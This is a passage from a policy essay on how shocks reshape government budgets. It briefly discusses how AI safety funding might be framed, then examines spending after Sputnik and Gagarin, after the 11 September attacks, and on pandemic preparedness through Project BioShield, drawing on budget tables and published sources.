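A frame that raises money may raise it for something other than safety. A defence ministry that accepts AI as a threat may decide to buy AI weapons. A government that believes it is in a race may pay for faster development and regard testing as a delay. The American Bazaar reports that Trump has opposed efforts to slow AI development, arguing that restrictions could help China. If rival governments reason the same way, each one's spending gives the others a reason to spend more, and all of them may end up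 less safe.

The objection applies to Britain as well. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, criticised AISI's partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security. It argued that such uses could themselves threaten national security because advanced models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

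Defenders of the security frame can reply that security agencies need many of the same tests that safety researchers want. Judging whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon requires testing the model, and some of the necessary knowledge is secret. AISI's new name gave it closer ties to people who have that knowledge, and loss of control stayed within its remit. In Washington, the language of security and standards also helped a testing centre survive under an administration that disliked the word "safety". Framing the centre's work purely as safety might have left it with no budget.

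This is a good defence of the security frame, because a government that fears what a model could do has to examine the model. It is a much weaker defence of the rivalry frame, because a government can respond to the fear of falling behind by spending everything on chips, data centres and researchers. That fear gives it an obvious reason to fund tests only when the model comes from a rival.

Even the security frame has drawbacks for AI safety. General cyber defence could absorb most of the money. An intelligence agency might also keep its test results secret, so outside researchers couldn't check or learn from them. How much the money helps AI safety depends largely on which office receives it and what the law or the budget documents require that office to do.

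### What the three views predict

The three views overlap, and Baumgartner and Jones contributed to two of them. None of the views was first developed to explain AI budgets, so some of these predictions are inferences.

| Question | Shocks | Accumulated pressure | Framing and venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a shock enough? | Sometimes, if it is sudden and visible and a remedy is ready | Only if the unmet need is already close to the threshold | No, unless it changes the image or brings in new decision-makers |
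| Where does the money go? | To preventing a repeat of the same event | To the problem that the government has neglected | To whatever the winning image calls for, through the office that takes over |
| Does it last? | Often not, because attention fades | Usually, because the need was real and cuts also meet resistance | Yes, if the change creates new institutions |
| Does preparation help? | Yes, mainly by having a proposal ready | Less, though measuring the unmet need would help to predict a jump | Yes, by establishing the image and finding a sympathetic venue beforehand |

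## Did Sputnik itself raise the money, or the way leaders presented it?

Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, reached orbit on 4 October 1957. Within a year the United States had created a space agency and a military research agency, passed a law to pay for science education, and more than tripled the yearly appropriation of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. But President Eisenhower thought the satellite posed no new danger, many Americans were unworried, and supporters of several of these programmes had been asking for money since before the launch. These are reasons to doubt the usual assumption behind the phrase "Sputnik moment", that the satellite itself caused these changes.

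### Nine weeks in 1957

The launch fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event fairly well. It was sudden and unprecedented, and although it hurt nobody, it revealed a possible harm. Mazuzan points out in *The National Science Foundation* that a country able to put a satellite into orbit could also build rockets to carry hydrogen bombs between continents.

Most Americans seem to have taken Sputnik calmly. International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958) records a talk by Donald Michael, a social psychologist who had collected the early polls. In one, 13 per cent thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least level with the Soviet Union. When Gallup polled people in Washington and Chicago, only half saw the satellite as a blow to American prestige.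 Michael thought any trauma was in Washington, where officials judged the public mood by the newspapers.

The polls were patchy, and some covered only one city or state. A US Information Agency analysis from the same month, reproduced by NASA, described "near-hysteria" in the United States. But that analysis was informal, and if its writers relied on the press, they may have made the mistake Michael describes.

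The furore took several days to build even in the press, according to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*. On 9 October Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite posed "no additional threat to the United States". His government had been working on its own satellite for two years. He was also less worried about Soviet missiles because he had photographs from secret flights over the Soviet Union, which he could not discuss in public.

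Two more events then made his position harder to defend. On 3 November the Soviet Union launched a second, much heavier satellite with a dog on board. On 6 December the rocket carrying the first American satellite exploded on the launch pad in front of television cameras. The shock that people remember as a single event was therefore at least three, including an American failure.

Meanwhile, others offered a more alarming interpretation. In the spring Eisenhower had asked a panel, first led by Rowan Gaither, to study civil defence. In a secret report on 7 November, it urged him to spend heavily on missiles and more than $20 billion on fallout shelters. Newspapers had the story by December. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings on 25 November, after an aide advised him that the issue could unite his party and make him president. His subcommittee heard more than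 70 witnesses. In January he told Senate Democrats that control of space meant control of the world.

The historian Robert Divine argues in *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993) that Eisenhower was right about the military balance but failed to reassure the country. By 13 January 1958, Eisenhower had changed his language. The Associated Press's *New Budget Totals $73.9 Billion; Includes Education Aid Program* (1958) reports that he presented the largest peacetime budget in American history as a start on "the dawning age of space conquest".

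### The money of 1958 and 1959

At the time, the American fiscal year began on 1 July, so fiscal 1958 was already three months in when Sputnik launched. Fiscal 1959 was the first budget officials could plan with the satellite in mind.

The Pentagon moved fastest, creating the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on 7 February 1958, four months after Sputnik's launch. Van Atta's *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* describes the agency as part of the reaction to a "singular event" that had a huge psychological and political effect, though it was not much of a technical achievement.

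Some of ARPA's half-billion-dollar budget in fiscal 1959 paid for projects that the armed services had already been running, according to a history that ARPA later commissioned from outside consultants, so not all of it was new spending. Over the next two years most of the space projects moved to NASA or back to the services, and by fiscal 1961 ARPA's budget had fallen to just over $200 million. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* gives the example of a large rocket designed by Wernher von Braun's team, which ARPA funded and NASA inherited. Adding up each agency's gains would therefore count some of the same projects twice.

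The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a clearer case because it took over little from other agencies. The table shows its obligations, the sums it committed to pay in each fiscal year. The figures come from two NSF tables, one in current dollars and one adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Current dollars (millions) | 2018 dollars (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 12.5 | 94 |
| 1956 | 16.0 | 117 |
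| 1957 | 38.6 | 274 |
| 1958 | 49.5 | 340 |
| 1959 | 132.9 | 899 |
| 1960 | 158.6 | 1,058 |

The rise from 1957 to 1959 meets the working test for a large reallocation, since spending more than tripled in both columns and ended above $100 million. But the NSF's spending had also more than doubled in fiscal 1957, which ended three months before the launch. Between 1955 and 1957, it tripled in current dollars and grew by a factor of 2.9 after inflation. Anyone looking only at those years might have expected fast growth to continue without a satellite.

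However, the earlier growth in the NSF's budget may have been ending when Sputnik revived it. Mazuzan reports that the agency's appropriation had levelled off at $40 million for fiscal 1958, before jumping to $134 million for 1959.

Congress also shifted the NSF's spending toward education. Between fiscal 1958 and 1959, spending on research grew 2.4 times, while spending on education grew 3.2 times. The NSF had been reluctant to train high-school teachers, but according to Mazuzan, reports about Soviet science lessons had led Congress to press for it even before Sputnik. More of the new money therefore went to the problem that worried Congress than the agency's own priorities would have suggested.

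The alarm didn't last long. According to the National Science Foundation's *Reappraisal and Reorganization*, the haste of late 1957 was "far less apparent" by 1958–59. Yet the NSF's spending rose by another 19 per cent in fiscal 1960, so its new budget did not depend on continued alarm.

### Old proposals with a new label

Much of what Congress funded after Sputnik had already been proposed before the launch. In early 1956 the White House budget office asked the NSF to study the state of research laboratories. The NSF reported in June 1957 that buildings were worn out, equipment was going out of date faster than before, and a rush of students was coming. It recommended cautious federal help. Mazuzan concludes that Sputnik "merely" pushed the government faster along a course the NSF had already recommended. Even so, the NSF's programme of grants for graduate laboratories didn't start until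 1960.

NASA was partly an old organisation too. When it opened on 1 October 1958, it took over nearly 8,000 employees from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research agency founded in 1915. According to NASA, Eisenhower's advisers had considered giving the civilian space programme to the Pentagon, the Atomic Energy Commission, a private contractor or a new science department. They chose to build on the existing committee instead.

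The clearest relabelling happened in education. Between 1947 and 1957, Congress rejected several bills for general aid to schools. Southern members feared that federal money would bring desegregation, Protestants and Catholics disagreed about church schools, and conservatives opposed any federal role. After the launch, Stewart McClure, clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, suggested promoting an education bill as a defence measure to improve its chances. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the bill's sponsors, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, then renamed it the National Defense Education Act.

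Eisenhower signed the *National Defense Education Act of 1958* on 2 September that year. It offered loans to students and money for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. It also authorised 1,000 graduate fellowships in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three. In all, the Act authorised about $1 billion over four years, although Congress still had to appropriate the money.

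Barbara Barksdale Clowse's *Brainpower for the Cold War* (1981) describes how supporters of federal aid to education used the alarm over Sputnik to overcome opponents who had stopped them before. FEE, a free-market group hostile to federal aid for schools, gives a similar account of the resulting law, the National Defense Education Act. It quotes a complaint about the act's "unbelievable remoteness from national defense considerations" and reports that members of Congress recognised the defence case as a "sales argument". The defence label was probably partly a selling point, since the law's supporters and opponents both describe it that way.

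That doesn't make the concern about scientists a pretence. *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* argues that the administration was already working on the shortage of scientific talent before the launch, which the familiar story leaves out by starting with Sputnik. The law was also more than an old bill with a new name. It paid for particular subjects and lent to individual students, which avoided some of the quarrels that had defeated general aid.

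### Gagarin, Kennedy and the larger jump

NASA's budget grew quickly under Eisenhower, but he did not want a race. In March 1958 his science advisers recommended what NASA's *Origins of U.S. Space Policy* calls a "cautiously measured pace". When he left office in January 1961, NASA's future was highly uncertain.

In March 1961 John F. Kennedy approved more money for rockets but put off deciding on the spacecraft for a flight to the Moon. On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Five days later Cuban exiles backed by the United States landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba and were quickly defeated. On 20 April Kennedy ordered a review of the space programme and put Lyndon Johnson, now his vice president, in charge of it.

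Johnson replied on 28 April. In his memorandum, reproduced in NASA's *Exploring the Unknown*, he named a Moon landing by 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. Both countries would need a far bigger rocket for a landing, so the Soviet lead in existing rockets mattered less. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a landing before the end of the decade.

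The next table shows what followed. Budget authority is the amount Congress allows an agency to commit, and these figures come from NASA's *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. The last column, which starts in 1962, comes from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* and is based on money paid out, which tends to lag behind budget authority.

| Fiscal year | Budget authority, current dollars (millions) | Budget authority, 2022 dollars (billions) | Share of federal spending (%) |
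|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 331 | 2.5 | |
| 1960 | 524 | 4.0 | |
| 1961 | 964 | 7.2 | |
| 1962 | 1,825 | 13.5 | 1.2 |
| 1963 | 3,673 | 26.9 | 2.3 |
| 1964 | 5,100 | 36.9 | 3.5 |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 37.3 | 4.3 |
| 1966 | 5,175 | 36.0 | 4.4 |
| 1967 | 4,966 | 33.6 | 3.4 |
| 1968 | 4,587 | 29.9 | 2.7 |
| 1969 | 3,991 | 24.9 | 2.3 |
| 1970 | 3,746 | 22.2 | 1.9 |

Fiscal 1961 ended five weeks after Kennedy's speech, so its budget was mostly Eisenhower's. From 1959 to 1961, NASA's budget grew 2.9 times in current dollars, just short of the working test. From 1961 to 1963, it grew 3.8 times, or 3.7 times after inflation, which easily meets the test.

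In percentage terms the second jump is less obvious. After inflation, NASA's budget rose by 56 per cent in fiscal 1960, 81 per cent in 1961, 87 per cent in 1962 and 99 per cent in 1963. On these figures, Kennedy continued rapid growth that had already begun. But some of the early growth came from projects that NASA took over from the military, so it wasn't all new money. Total federal space spending, which such transfers mostly leave unchanged, rose by 36 per cent in fiscal 1960 and by 82 per cent in 1962, not adjusted for inflation.

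Doubling a budget of a billion dollars is also much harder than doubling one of a few hundred million. In 2022 dollars, NASA's yearly budget grew by $4.7 billion between 1959 and 1961, and by another $30 billion between 1961 and 1965. A large federal budget can absorb the first increase. The second took NASA past 4 per cent of federal spending, which required a president willing to put it ahead of other things.

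### The fall before the landing

NASA's budget authority peaked in fiscal 1965. By fiscal 1969, which ended three weeks before the first Moon landing, it had fallen by a third after inflation.

Much of the decline came from NASA needing less money once it had designed the rockets and paid for the factories and launch sites, rather than from fading public interest. *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) attributes the lower costs of 1967 and 1968 to Apollo's move from development and procurement into operations.

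That explains why Apollo's costs fell but not why no new project of similar size replaced it. Competition for money is probably part of the reason. As the Vietnam War grew, the military's share of federal spending rose from 41.3 per cent in 1965 to 45.1 per cent in 1968, according to the U.S. Government Printing Office. The share for what is now the Department of Health and Human Services rose from 4.0 to 7.3 per cent over the same years, as Medicare began. Some parts of the government still supported spending on space. NASA figures show the Pentagon's space budget rising from $1.57 billion in 1965 to $2.01 billion in 1969, in current dollars, while NASA's was falling.

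The NSF's spending held up better than NASA's. It peaked in 1968, and in 1970 it was still 84 per cent of that peak after inflation, compared with 59 per cent for NASA. The NSF also had more sources of support. Mazuzan credits much of its growth in the 1960s to baby boomers reaching university and to President Johnson's social programmes. Universities could also keep proposing new research, whereas NASA had promised to complete a specific goal.

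Neither agency's budget fell back to its earlier level. NASA's 1970 budget was still about three times its 1961 budget after inflation, and the NSF's was almost nine times its 1957 level.

### One shock, several results

The shock view gets the timing right. Bills that had failed for ten years passed within eleven months of Sputnik's launch. Kennedy had been putting off a decision on the Moon, but within six weeks of Gagarin's flight he asked Congress for a landing. According to the ARPA history, federal research spending accelerated more sharply after Sputnik, and for longer, than it had in the Second World War or the Korean War. All this probably wouldn't have happened on the same schedule without the Soviet launches.

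But a shock that everyone experienced can't explain why some programmes gained so much more than others. Fallout shelters are the best example. An official panel had a detailed proposal ready, the public feared nuclear war, and the press reported the panel's warnings in alarming terms. But Eisenhower disliked the idea, and shelters never got close to the funding the panel wanted. Similarly, Congress paid for science teaching but still didn't pass general aid for building schools, even though people had complained about overcrowded classrooms for years.

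Framing explains more of these differences. Science teaching fit a story about falling behind Soviet engineers much better than school buildings did. New congressional committees also mattered. In 1958 both chambers created permanent committees for space, and the House committee also oversaw science policy, including the NSF. Their members now had a reason to defend these budgets every year. The calm early polls suggest that convincing Congress and the press there was cause for alarm mattered more than convincing the public.

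Calling education a defense matter wasn't enough on its own, however. Congress had already put the word "defense" in the official name of the interstate highway system in 1956, but education bills kept failing until Sputnik made the link between education and defense believable. Most likely, the launches made Congress willing to spend money, and a few well-placed people, including a committee clerk, a Senate leader and two presidents, did much to decide what it went to.

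It is harder to tell whether events or Kennedy himself drove his decision, because he faced a Soviet triumph and an American humiliation in the same week. A rough comparison is September 1959, when a Soviet probe became the first spacecraft to hit the Moon and Eisenhower kept to his measured pace. This suggests that a Soviet first did not automatically lead to a program like Apollo. It doesn't prove that the president made the difference, because a human in orbit was a bigger story than a probe.

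Accumulated pressure is most convincing as an explanation for the spending on laboratories and teachers, because officials had documented those needs before the launch. Even there, the government had already been responding to the problem, since the NSF's spending tripled between 1955 and 1957. Accumulated pressure hardly explains Apollo, because nobody had been recording a growing national need for a Moon landing, and the government's own scientists had advised going slowly. Apollo's cost came from its goal, which Johnson's review had recommended because the United States could win.

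## Does emergency money go where the risk is? Spending after 11 September 2001

Sputnik hurt nobody, so it is a weak guide to how governments spend after a real disaster. On 11 September 2001, hijackers from the Islamist group al-Qaeda seized four airliners, flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and killed nearly 3,000 people. Three days later, when nobody yet knew whether more attacks were coming or what would stop them, Congress passed a $40 billion emergency spending law.

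### The money

The law reserved at least half of the $40 billion for recovery in the places attacked. More emergency money followed. The Heritage Foundation's *The FY 2006 Budget Request for Homeland Security* counts a total of $64 billion for fiscal 2001 and 2002. It estimates that perhaps a third went to homeland security, meaning work to prevent or prepare for terrorist attacks inside the country.

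In November 2001 Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over air passenger screening from private firms. A year later Congress created the Department of Homeland Security by merging 22 agencies, the largest reorganisation of the federal government since 1947.

The table comes from *Federal Funding for Homeland Security*, a 2004 brief by the Congressional Budget Office. Amounts are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and the totals include fees and mandatory spending.

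| Fiscal year | Regular appropriations | Supplemental appropriations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 15.0 | 3.6 | 20.7 |
| 2002 | 17.0 | 12.3 | 33.0 |
| 2003 | 32.1 | 5.9 | 42.5 |
| 2004 (estimate) | 36.1 | 0.1 | 41.4 |

Without the supplement Congress voted after the attacks, spending in 2001 was about $17 billion. By 2003 the total was 2.5 times that. So even after the worst terrorist attack in history, spending across the field as a whole grew too little to meet the working test for a large reallocation, although some programmes met it easily. The health department's share rose from $0.3 billion in 2001 to $4.1 billion in 2003, mostly for biodefence after someone posted anthrax to politicians and journalists. Grants to states and cities rose from almost nothing to $3.5 billion.

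The supplemental column shows how quickly emergency spending can become part of the regular budget. In 2002, more than a third of the money was supplemental. By 2004, almost none was, because Congress had more than doubled regular appropriations.

### New money and new labels

Another set of official figures makes the jump look far bigger, but its figures for 2002 and 2003 cover different spending. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Proposed Homeland Security Budget for 2013* (2012) lists $12.7 billion in 2012 dollars of regular funding for combating terrorism in 2002, and a total of $51.1 billion for 2003, about four times as much. From 2003, officials counted all border and aviation security, which they had previously left out, and the 2003 figure also includes supplemental money. The 2004 brief avoids most of this problem by using 2001 figures that the White House had adjusted to the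 new definition, though it warns that comparisons with earlier years remain unreliable.

The Pentagon later changed its own method of counting, which doubled its homeland security figure between 2004 and 2005.

Roughly $15 billion of the new Department of Homeland Security's 2004 budget, or 40 per cent, was new money for homeland security, before allowing for inflation. The full budget was about $37 billion, but $13 billion of that paid for other work that the department's agencies had brought with them, such as marine safety and disaster relief. The same agencies had already been spending about $9 billion on homeland security before the attacks.

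Spending had also been growing before the attacks, as the National Science Foundation's had before Sputnik. Funding for combating terrorism rose by almost 60 per cent after inflation between 1998 and 2002, not counting the emergency money.

### The Hart-Rudman plan

The design for the department predated the attacks. In 1998 President Clinton and Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, agreed on a broad review of national security, which led to the Hart-Rudman Commission, chaired by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. On 31 January 2001 the commission warned that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years, and it proposed a National Homeland Security Agency. According to Salon's *We predicted it* (2001), the agency would have taken the Border Patrol from the Justice Department, the Coast Guard from Transportation and Customs from the Treasury, and absorbed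 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

The Los Angeles Times' *New Anti-Terror Cabinet Agency Urged* reported the proposal the next day, but few other newspapers covered it at length. Little happened next, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded*. Congress held about half a dozen short hearings that touched on the report, and only two senators attended one in April 2001. One of them asked how to win public support for the new agency, and Rudman replied that experts had told him people would never understand the danger "until it happens". He later said the report "went into a dustbin at the White House".

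In a briefing on 10 September, officials from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) told congressional staff that radical animal rights and environmental groups were the country's greatest terrorist threat.

After the attacks, President Bush first appointed a White House coordinator, the former governor Tom Ridge, instead of putting the plan into effect. The commission's executive director, Charles Boyd, argued against stopping there in *Prepared Statement of Charles G. Boyd* (2001). He told senators that once fear declined even slightly, the old agencies would try to regain control of their money and missions. Bush proposed a department in June 2002. Hart and Rudman testified at the U.S. Senate hearing on his bill, and the printed record reproduces parts of their report.

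The commission thus supplied much of the department's design, and it had done more than anyone to popularise the phrase "homeland security". But the budget did not come from its proposals. Boyd said the commission was "not proposing to spend vastly more money", and Congress had voted the largest emergency sums before the department existed. In Kingdon's terms, a proposal was ready when the policy window opened, but it determined who would run the programmes more than how much money they would get.

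It is also unclear whether acting earlier would have prevented the attacks. Rudman himself thought that adopting every recommendation immediately "probably wouldn't have made a difference".

### Was it worth the cost?

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart tried to work out whether the extra spending had been worthwhile. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, use a standard formula from risk analysis:

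benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses from the attack × reduction in risk

They estimate that yearly spending has risen by $75 billion since 2001: $50 billion in federal homeland security, $15 billion in intelligence and $10 billion in state and local spending. They assume that older security measures and a more watchful public had already cut the risk by 50 per cent, and that the new spending cut it by a further 45 percentage points. They consider the second figure generous, partly because people usually take the cheapest and most effective precautions first.

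They then rearrange the formula to find how many attacks would have to be on the way each year for the new spending to pay for itself. For attacks that cost $100 million each, that is $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 a year. The table gives the results for larger attacks.

| Loss from one attack | Example | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A car bomb like the one that failed in Times Square in 2010 | 1,667 a year |
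| $5 billion | The London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | 5 every six years |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear bomb in central Manhattan | 1 every 30 years |

Islamist extremists killed about 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones in the years after 2001. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that delays at American airports led some travellers to drive instead of fly, causing 500 or more extra road deaths a year. They conclude that the increase in spending was excessive, but allow that particular measures may have been worth the money.

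Attacks may have been rare because the spending worked. Mueller and Stewart answer that, by the usual standards for acceptable risk, the spending would have had to prevent more than 3,000 deaths a year to be justified, and that all the plots uncovered in the United States since 2001 would have killed far fewer people had they succeeded. This is persuasive about the known plots, but nobody can count the people the spending deterred from plotting at all.

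The nuclear row matters more. If the chance of a $5 trillion attack were 1 per cent a year, the new spending would lose $53 billion a year. At 5 per cent it would gain $38 billion. The spending breaks even at about 3 per cent, and no record of past attacks can show whether the true figure is above or below that. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who believes the higher figure should spend the money on stopping nuclear terrorism, not on guarding ordinary buildings. That seems right, because most of the new measures could not have cut the nuclear risk by close to 45 per cent. The same calculation for AI would have the same problem, because the worst outcomes would also dominate the result and people don't agree on their probability.

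Heavy spending in 2002 was also reasonable given what officials believed at the time. Intelligence estimates put as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives in the country, and New York's mayor expected dozens more attacks. By 2005, though, the FBI had found no true sleeper cells, and the budget kept growing for another four years.

The department measured risk poorly, which may have kept officials from correcting course. It often rated possible targets by adding a score of up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences to a score of up to 20 for the likelihood of attack. A site with 80 points for vulnerability and consequences but no chance of attack would therefore outrank a site with 50 points that terrorists were certain to attack. Multiplying the two scores would have given the first site a zero. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that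 the department's risk analyses, except those for natural disasters, deserved "only low confidence".

### Wyoming and New York

Grants to the states allow the best comparison of spending with risk, because Congress wrote part of the formula into law. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 guaranteed each state 0.75 per cent of the total, so 37.5 per cent of the money went to the 50 states regardless of population or risk. The law did not specify how to divide the rest, and the Department of Homeland Security chose to divide it by population, as Reese (2005) explains in *Homeland Security Grant Formulas*.

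*Fiscal Year 2005 Homeland Security Grant Program* (Reese, 2005) reports the grants for that year. The main state programme gave Wyoming, with about half a million people, $18.00 a head and New York $2.57. A separate programme for cities, which did take account of threats, gave New York State $221 million and Wyoming nothing. With all the grants included, the gap narrowed to $27.80 a head for Wyoming and $15.54 for New York.

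These figures are partly defensible, because a state needs some emergency equipment however few people live there, and New York still received about 21 times as much as Wyoming in total. Joe Moore, Wyoming's homeland security chief, defended the state's share in Stateline's *On the Record* (2005). He pointed to hazardous cargo on its highways and railways, millions of visitors to its national parks, and winter storms that cut towns off from outside help. Police had also used a grant-funded robot to deal with nine pipe bombs. Most of these are good reasons to prepare for accidents, but weaker reasons to give Wyoming seven times as much per person as New York from a programme against terrorism.

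Critics called the grants pork-barrel spending, meaning money that politicians steer to their own voters. Prante and Bohara (2008), in *What Determines Homeland Security Spending?*, tested this on the state grants of 2004 to 2006 and found that funding rose with measures of terrorism risk and had no positive relationship with political influence or party. The formula itself can still bias funding toward small states, because a guaranteed minimum helps all of them, whoever represents them.

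*What Does Homeland Security Spending Buy?* argues that many grants paid for questionable purchases, and that some of the wider spending addressed risks that may have been obsolete.

The formula proved hard to change. In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the president had set up to investigate the attacks, said that the grants should follow risk and not become "general revenue sharing". Both chambers passed bills that would have tied the grants more closely to risk, but negotiators dropped the provisions from the final law. Every state has two senators, so many senators have reason to defend a formula that favours small states.

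Congress reduced the smallest states' grants without having to vote openly to lower the 0.75 per cent guarantee. Dueker and Martinek (2006), in *Political Economy of State Homeland Security Grants*, show that it shrank the state programme and put more money into programmes without the guarantee. The smallest states' grants fell from about $18 to about $13 a head, roughly what a cut in the guarantee to 0.55 per cent would have done.

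### Hurricane Katrina

In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed well over a thousand people. Many critics blamed the new Department of Homeland Security for a slow and confused response. FEMA had lost its independence when it joined the department in 2003, and these critics argued that preparing for terrorists had displaced preparing for storms.

That year's grants partly support this. Only about 7 per cent of the $2.5 billion that Reese lists went to the general emergency management programme. States had to match that money dollar for dollar, while the main anti-terrorism grants required no match, so a state with a tight budget had a reason to prepare for terrorism first. Louisiana received $2.9 million for emergency management, while New Orleans alone received $9.3 million from the anti-terrorism programme for cities.

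However, much of the equipment and training could be used for both terrorist attacks and natural disasters, and the neglect of prevention began before the attacks. Earlier in 2001, the Bush administration had ended Project Impact, which helped towns prepare for disasters. The Army Corps of Engineers, which never joined the Department of Homeland Security, built the floodwalls that failed in New Orleans.

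Broader evidence also suggests a smaller effect than the critics described. May, Sapotichne and Workman (2009), in *Widespread Policy Disruption*, examined how terrorism had affected several fields of public risk over 25 years. Terrorism disrupted some fields and not others, and more attention from policymakers often did not lead to more policymaking. The reorganisation also changed the involvement of federal agencies less than its size would suggest. The specialists, committees and agencies already working in each field seem to have limited much of the disruption. This suggests that FEMA lost standing and some attention, but that terrorism did not take over disaster policy altogether.

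Public concern may have pushed in the same direction. *Event-Driven Changes in Homeland Security Risk Perception* (Lundberg, 2026) used surveys from 2016 and found that terrorist attacks raised people's concern more than natural hazards did. If voters react this way, politicians will find it easier to raise money to protect against terrorist attacks than against natural hazards.

### How the new base held

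Homeland security spending peaked in 2009 at $76 billion in 2012 dollars. By 2012, more than ten years after the attacks, it had fallen only to $68 billion, all of it regular funding. The main agencies' shares had barely changed since 2008, which suggests that no one was regularly shifting money to match new risk assessments.

Part of this stability is unsurprising, because the Coast Guard and the Border Patrol had existed for decades and would have needed money anyway. Federal pay and benefits also grew faster than prices in general, so some of the increase bought no additional security.

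The new programmes also became hard to cut. The TSA had to staff airport checkpoints every day, and a large cut would have meant longer queues within weeks. Fees from travellers and airlines covered some of its costs. The Congressional Budget Office puts the TSA's 2012 funding at $7.8 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for the TSA and air marshals together in 2002 (not adjusted for inflation).

States had to pass most of their grants on to local governments, which gave police and fire departments across the country a reason to defend the programme. Moore told Stateline that a substantial amount of Wyoming's money was going into a statewide radio network. Such a network takes years to build and then needs maintenance, so each year's grant helps justify the next. Equipment makers also had reason to want the spending to continue. Full-body airport scanners alone were to cost $1.2 billion a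 year, and Mueller and Stewart found no sign that the department had compared the scanners' costs with their benefits.

Congress added still more defenders, because each committee with a say over the Department of Homeland Security could lose some influence if its part of the department shrank. The Hart-Rudman Commission had wanted a single homeland security committee in each chamber. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, over 100 committees and subcommittees claimed a say over the department in 2011–13, more than when the department began.

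Fear of blame may have mattered as much as any of these interests. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows as saying that "the political incentives here work only one way". If no attack follows a spending increase, its supporters can say that it worked, and if one does, they can ask for more. A politician who proposes a cut gets no credit if no attack follows and all the blame if one does. This would keep a budget high even if no contractor lobbied for it. But it doesn't determine how high, since Britain, Canada and Australia spent less than half as much in proportion, and their politicians do not seem to have suffered for it.

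Protecting the border with Mexico was also one reason for the 2009 increase. In 2012 Congress gave the border agency more money for the same purpose while cutting FEMA's homeland security funding. Programmes that Congress had expanded to stop terrorists could survive as fear of terrorism declined because they also helped control immigration.

Over twenty years, the agencies have lasted better than the grants. The department and the TSA still exist, but the main state grant programme now distributes about $415 million a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Homeland Security Grant Programs* (2026), compared with about $1.06 billion in 2005. Having recipients in every state did not prevent that fall, perhaps because shrinking a grant is much easier than closing an airport checkpoint. *6 U.S.C. § 605* still guarantees each state a minimum share, which Congress reset in 2007 at 0.375 per cent, half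 the original figure.

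## Does emergency money last? Pandemic preparedness and vaccines

The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people and began two decades of emergency spending on disease. While homeland security funding rose after one major shock and then stayed level for a long time, pandemic preparedness had six alarms in twenty years. Congress voted extra money after each, which makes it possible to compare how much of the money lasted after each one. Much of the lasting money now goes through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a federal agency that pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests for emergencies.

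| Alarm | First request | Congress provided | Time from request to law | Later spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | About $6 billion over ten years | $5.6 billion for 2004–13 | 8 months | $850 million in 2026 |
| Bird flu, 2005 | $7.1 billion | $6.1 billion in two parts | 59 days for the first part | $100 million for the health department in 2007 |
| Swine flu, 2009 | $1.5 billion | $7.7 billion, mostly conditional | 55 days | No separate budget, but pandemic flu got $335 million in 2025 |
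| Ebola, 2014 | $6.2 billion | $5.4 billion | 41 days | Some moved to Zika, and a small hospital network survives |
| Zika, 2016 | $1.9 billion | $1.1 billion | 220 days | No large budget of its own |
| Covid-19, 2020 | $2.5 billion | $8.3 billion, then far more | 11 days | BARDA's research budget rose from $562 million in 2019 to about $1 billion in 2026 |

### Project BioShield

Anthrax and smallpox are so rare that governments were likely to be the only buyers of new treatments. Companies therefore had little reason to spend the millions of dollars needed to develop one, as the Congressional Research Service (2006) explains. In response, President Bush announced Project BioShield in January 2003, a promise that the government would buy these products if companies could make them.

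To make the promise believable, Congress set aside $5.6 billion for ten years. The reserve came from the homeland security spending law for fiscal 2004, according to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that now runs these programmes. Congress provided the money before it passed the programme's own law, the Project BioShield Act, in July 2004.

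A weakness of the promise was that companies got most of the money only on delivery. In November 2004 the health department agreed to pay VaxGen, a small Californian firm, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had to finance the development itself, ran into technical trouble and missed its deadlines, and the department cancelled the contract in December 2006. That same month Congress created BARDA, which could pay companies during the late, expensive stages of development and took over BioShield's purchases (Congressional Research Service, *Project BioShield*, 2011). About three years later, BARDA's *CBRN Medical Countermeasures Stockpile Building Programs* listed 17 stockpiled products against six threats.

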